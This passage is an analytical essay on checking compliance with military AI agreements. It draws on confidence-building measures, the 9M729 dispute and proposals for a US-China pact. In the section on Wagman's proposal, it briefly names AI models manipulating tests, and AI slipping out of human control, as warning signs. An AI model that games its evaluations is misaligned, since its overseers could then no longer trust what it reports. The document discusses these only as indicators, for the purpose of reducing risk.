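Supporters want to start with confidence-building measures because they take few resources and governments can agree on them quickly. Shoker and colleagues argue that these measures need fewer negotiating parties than treaties, are easier to change, and can "start small" and grow into formal rules. On this view, they also lay the groundwork for verification by establishing shared terms, routine data exchanges and relationships between officers. Puscas gives a small example from cybersecurity: in 2013, OSCE members agreed to exchange lists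 of their national terms and work toward a common glossary.

Critics fear that governments will adopt confidence-building measures and go no further. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye wanted to prioritize these measures, while Pakistan insisted that they complement rather than replace binding rules. Britain argued that states would need them even with a treaty. A state can also get credit for taking part while it cheats, as the Soviet Union did with the yearly biological weapons declarations, which are officially confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Scharre, who favor such measures, accept that a country could make itself vulnerable if it cut back its military AI because it believed its rivals were following a code of conduct.

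Supporters of confidence-building measures have one good example from European history. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm Document, the first inspection of its kind on Soviet territory. Four months later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which allowed far more intrusive inspections. The Minsk visit showed both militaries that foreign officers could visit an exercise without disaster, though it cannot have caused the treaty, which was already nearly finished.

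The record before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is much worse. In January 2022 Russia refused a Latvian inspection of two regions near Ukraine and Belarus, citing the pandemic. It then sent troops to Belarus for an exercise it said was too small to require notice under the Vienna Document. NATO estimated that about 30,000 Russian troops were there, some of them from units based east of the Urals, which the yearly data exchange did not cover. On 11 February Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its military activity. Russia gave no adequate answer, skipped the meeting that followed, and invaded on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

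The critics are right that Russia used the thresholds, the pandemic and the language of exercises as cover while it prepared for war. Their claim about false confidence fits 2014 better than 2022. In March 2014 Russia's defense ministry cited foreign inspections as evidence that it was not conducting threatening activity near Ukraine, a few months before its troops fought there. In early 2022 the Vienna Document reassured few governments. Washington and London publicly predicted an invasion, and the governments that doubted them mostly thought Russia would lose too much by invading.

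The supporters' claim about habits also did badly, because Russia dropped the habits when they became inconvenient. Its refusal to explain itself gave other states only weak evidence, because in April 2021 it had massed troops near Ukraine and skipped the same kind of meeting, but had not attacked. Suppose that 95 percent of states planning an invasion would refuse to explain, as would 80 percent of states that only wanted to intimidate a neighbor. An observer who had put the chance of an invasion at 50 percent should then have raised it to about 54 percent after the refusal.

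The Vienna Document was a poor warning system against a state that had decided to attack. That does not rule out starting with confidence-building measures, because the Incidents at Sea Agreement was not designed to stop a planned war either, and it probably made accidental war less likely. India and China's border agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think the norm against using firearms there probably kept the death toll down.

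For military AI, this favors starting with encounter rules and crisis lines while verification talks continue. It also favors not treating participation as proof of human control. The risk of false confidence may be greater than it was in Europe. In February 2022 the United States could compare Russia's statements with satellite images and tell other governments that there were between 169,000 and 190,000 Russian personnel in and near Ukraine. If Southland announced an exercise with 300 remotely operated drones, a satellite could count the drones but not show whether anyone was operating them.

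## How allies and adversaries differ as checkers

Allies see more of one another's armed forces than adversaries do because they fight together, buy each other's weapons and exchange intelligence. Both can count a country's drones by satellite, but an ally may also have an officer in the control room. But allies are reluctant to embarrass a government they depend on. An adversary has less access but searches harder, and other countries discount its accusations because it gains from being believed.

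In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because British officials thought the American strikes on them were illegal. The British government would not comment, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. If the report was true, a close ally had judged American conduct illegal and acted on that judgment without publishing anything.

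### NATO's common principles

NATO's members have promised one another to follow six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation (NATO, 2022). These principles resemble the measures in the Political Declaration and are about as flexible. Under governability, for example, members promise "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to switch a system off, but they don't promise that an officer will approve each attack.

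Unlike the Declaration, NATO's text links the principles to certification. Its reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, "including through established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The "and/or" lets a member certify its own systems, and the other members might then see only the certificate. NATO's review board for data and AI began writing a common standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether the board did so. A common standard would be most useful to a checking state if that state's engineers could run the tests on another member's system.

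Allies probably learn more from equipment they use together. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the Palantir platform that American forces later used against Iran. Allied officers who work with it can see whether the screen shows how old a target's entry is, an open question about the strike on the school in Minab. But they can't assume the Pentagon's version has the same settings or data.

### What a buyer can demand

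A buyer can require checks in its contract. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for failures. They also want governments to publish specific requirements, such as acceptable error rates and testing protocols. They warn that demanding assurances does not verify them, so a buyer needs its own experts or outside evaluators it trusts.

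Their report is mostly about companies. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, adds questions that matter more when the supplier is foreign, including which country's laws it must obey, what it owes its home government and whether it can update the software remotely. A contract that drew on both works might give the buyer these rights:

- **Testing:** to run its own test cases on every version, with agreed limits on errors.
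- **Documents:** to receive test records, known faults and whatever its lawyers need for a legal review.
- **Updates:** to get a log of every change, and to retest the system before installing a new version.
- **Audit:** to inspect the supplier's records and those of its subcontractors, or send a third party to do so.
- **Exit:** to suspend or end the contract if the system fails.

Legal review gives some buyers extra leverage. Most American allies, unlike the United States, have a treaty duty to review new weapons, so they can truthfully say that they cannot lawfully buy a system whose documents they have not seen.

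Suppliers still refuse some requests for access. In 2009 the United States said it would not give the F-35 fighter's source code to any of the eight countries that had helped pay for its development. Buying quickly also weakens the buyer's position. Goussac and Boulanin note that a 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring, but they find it unclear how the department will apply such guidance now that it wants to buy AI much faster.

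A buyer's tests also show only how the systems it bought behave. If Southland, the insincere imaginary state, sold drones that always wait for approval and kept a different version for itself, the buyer could honestly report that the drones had passed every test. A buyer that found a flaw would have a good reason to keep quiet, because its own soldiers would be relying on those drones.

### What a partner learns from a joint strike

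In a coalition air campaign, each country usually has an officer in the operations center who can refuse targets on its behalf. This officer can ask whether software proposed a target, who approved it and how old the information about it is. After the attack, the officer's country has its own pilots' video. It will rarely see the proposals that its ally's officers rejected, or learn which version of a model ranked the targets.

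In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosion destroyed much of the surrounding neighborhood and killed at least 70 people. The Dutch government acknowledged its role only in November 2019, after journalists had revealed it. An official Dutch inquiry reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence. Nobody has suggested that AI chose the target, but a partner that received a target from an AI system would likewise know very little about why it had been chosen.

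An ally could check part of the system against what it already knows. For example, it could pick 300 schools and clinics its own staff have visited and ask to see their entries in the target database on the spot. If none is listed as a military site, the ally can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of similar entries contain that error. An adversary could hardly ask for such a demonstration, since it would reveal which buildings the other side was watching.

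### When a rival confirms a claim

Given how little an adversary can see, it may seem odd to value its opinion. The argument for doing so is as follows:

1. A rival gains from exposing a violation, so it searches hard and publishes what it finds.
2. A rival gains nothing by vouching for an enemy that is cheating.
3. Therefore, if a rival with good access confirms that a state is complying, the state probably is.

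Under the INF Treaty, for example, Soviet officers watched the United States destroy 846 missiles. When the officers agreed that the missiles were gone, a third country had little reason to doubt them.

The objection is that the first premise often fails. A rival that finds a violation may say nothing, to protect a spy or to save the accusation for a negotiation. It may also invent a violation. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely each public statement might be if the claiming state is honest and if it is cheating.

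| Public statement | By an adversary | By an ally |
|---|---|---|
| "They are complying" | 30% if honest, 2% if cheating | 90% if honest, 55% if cheating |
| Nothing | 55% if honest, 38% if cheating | 9% if honest, 30% if cheating |
| "They are cheating" | 15% if honest, 60% if cheating | 1% if honest, 15% if cheating |

With these numbers, an adversary's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 15 and would raise an observer's confidence from 50 percent to 94 percent, while an ally's would raise it only to 62 percent. An ally's accusation is stronger evidence than an adversary's, because it is 15 times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is not, compared with 4 times for an adversary's. Each checker is most believable when it says something it would rather not say. An adversary's silence is weak evidence because it is almost equally likely whether or not the state is cheating.

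With AI, rivals may never get as far as confirming each other's claims. Dong writes that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that a Chinese pledge no outsider has verified does little to reassure Washington.

An accuser's motives hardly matter if it publishes evidence that others can reproduce. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where witnesses had described a "yellow rain". Scientists in several countries didn't have to trust the American account, because they could examine samples themselves. They found mostly pollen, and the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Anyone can likewise download an open-weight model and repeat a rival's tests on it, but outsiders can rarely do this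 with a military system.

### The 9M729 dispute

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long it can take to persuade even allies when the evidence is secret. The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometers, but states could test missiles over longer distances from fixed land launchers if the missiles were meant for ships or aircraft.

Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia exploited this in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either test could have been legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

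The accusation therefore depended on showing that both tests used the same missile, which closely resembled legal ones from the same design bureau. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this complexity partly explains why the Obama administration had not published a "smoking gun". The main events, mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, were:

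- **2008:** The United States noticed suspicious activity. It began to tell members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in 2013.
- **July 2014:** The State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation. It did not name the missile or cite its evidence.
- **Late 2017:** The United States published the missile's name. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said its range was legal.
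- **20 October 2018:** President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty.
- **27 November 2018:** Dutch ministers told their parliament that they could "independently confirm" the missile.
- **30 November 2018:** Coats explained the two kinds of test in public.
- **4 December 2018:** NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding.
- **2 August 2019:** The American withdrawal took effect and the treaty lapsed.

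The United States suspected a violation from 2008 but made no public accusation until 2014. Those first six years fit the objection that rivals may stay silent.

Coats did some of the persuading in private, traveling to Brussels to brief NATO officials in the week before the ministers' statement, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*.

In NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the ministers "strongly support" the finding that Russia was in "material breach". Allies that had studied only American files added little to the American accusation, so the statement counts for less than 28 independent confirmations. The Dutch statement was stronger evidence because the ministers claimed to have information of their own, although The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile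 Violating INF Treaty* (2018) notes that they did not specify the intelligence. NATO's endorsement is also weaker because Trump had already announced the withdrawal, and the allies had reason to show unity whatever they thought of the evidence. Still, they were free to refuse, as France and Germany had refused to support the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

People outside these governments had much less information. The Dutch Socialist Party complained in *Termination of the INF treaty must be prevented at all costs* (2019) that even members of parliament had seen no proof. *Wanted*, a commentary from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, points out that a government advisory council had written of "belief" in the violation, not "evidence".

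Russia's evidence was no better. In January 2019 it showed the 9M729 missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, and said the missile was slightly longer than a legal one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. They argued that the canister could not settle how far the missile flew, and they were right, because Russia could have shown the same canister whether or not it was cheating.

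Better evidence came after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at it 23 times since August, reportedly at targets more than 1,200 kilometers away. Ukraine is not neutral, but outside experts can examine wreckage and measure distances on a map. It is still unclear whether Russia had changed the missile since 2019.

Southland could use the same trick with drones by letting software choose targets in trials with unarmed drones and having officers approve every shot in trials with live weapons. Satellite images would show two seemingly harmless programs, but an ally's engineer who worked on both might notice that they used the same software.

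### What follows detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?", what a government would do once it had caught a violator. He argued that a state thinking of cheating considers the response it expects as well as the risk of being caught. Democracies in particular may look for reasons not to respond.

In its simplest form, cheating is a bad bet only if

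*p* × *r* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *r* is the chance that the other side then responds, *C* is how much the response hurts and *G* is the gain from cheating. Suppose *G* is 10 and *C* is 40. If the other side responds only 20 percent of the time, even certain detection does not deter, because the expected loss is 8. If it responds half the time, a 60 percent chance of detection is enough, because the expected loss is 12. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements mostly leaves this problem out, since it assumes that a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal.

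Governments have sometimes rewarded open violations. In March 1935 Germany announced it was bringing back conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than the treaty allowed.

The American response to the 9M729 was firmer but also failed. After four years of complaints, the Trump administration announced in December 2017 that it would begin research on a similar missile, which the treaty allowed, and take economic measures against organizations that had helped build the Russian one. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions. The last step available was withdrawal, which also released Russia from the treaty. Coats thought that Russia probably wanted to be free of the limits, but also that it had aimed to keep the United States bound while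 it built the missiles in secret. If so, withdrawal ended Russia's one-sided advantage but did not remove any of its missiles.

Allies can respond in smaller, quicker ways, such as refusing a target, withholding intelligence or ending their funding for a system. Rivals have less cooperation to withdraw, which tempts them toward drastic measures. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a theory by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that states will deter one another by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects with cyberattacks or even missiles.

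Attacking a rival's dangerous AI projects would be safe only if states could recognize them reliably. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a rival's secret projects is dangerous, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the rest. Only about 15 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones.

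### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, wants governments to settle the response in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on values or military uses, but that neither gains from losing control of an AI system. Her proposal has three parts:

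1. **Warning signs.** The two governments agree on early indicators of danger, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sudden rise in computing.
2. **Brakes.** They agree beforehand which development steps will slow or stop when the indicators show that danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up.
3. **Costs.** They make cheating detectable and expensive enough that keeping the pact is in each side's interest. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible.

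The second part partly answers Iklé, because a government that has already promised a specific response has fewer excuses for delay. But someone still has to decide whether an indicator has reached the agreed level, and most of the indicators depend on data that only the developers hold. A company that hid how much of its research AI was doing would hide both the violation and the warning sign.

In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes panels of independent experts, modeled on the FATF, to judge whether countries comply. Countries that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. She thinks a US-China understanding would not be enough without a wider coalition such as the G20. The panels would also reduce the problem of biased accusers, since the verdict would not come from a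 rival alone.

The FATF's record is less encouraging when the country is a great power. Its public listing of a country makes foreign banks wary of that country, which has pushed many smaller countries to change their laws. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist the country, although Ukraine had asked it to. If a panel found the United States or China in breach, it would need other governments to punish one of their largest trading partners.

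Others doubt that the two governments will accept anything so binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in July that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the official AI dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and says even an agreement on red lines is too ambitious for the dialogue's next phase. The Carnegie Endowment expects each country to reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does, while talks make each more aware of the other's safety practices. Checking matters less where this works, because a state that takes a precaution for its own sake gains little by secretly abandoning it. This is true of precautions against losing control of a model, but not of a promise to keep officers in charge of drones if an army expects to win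 by breaking it.
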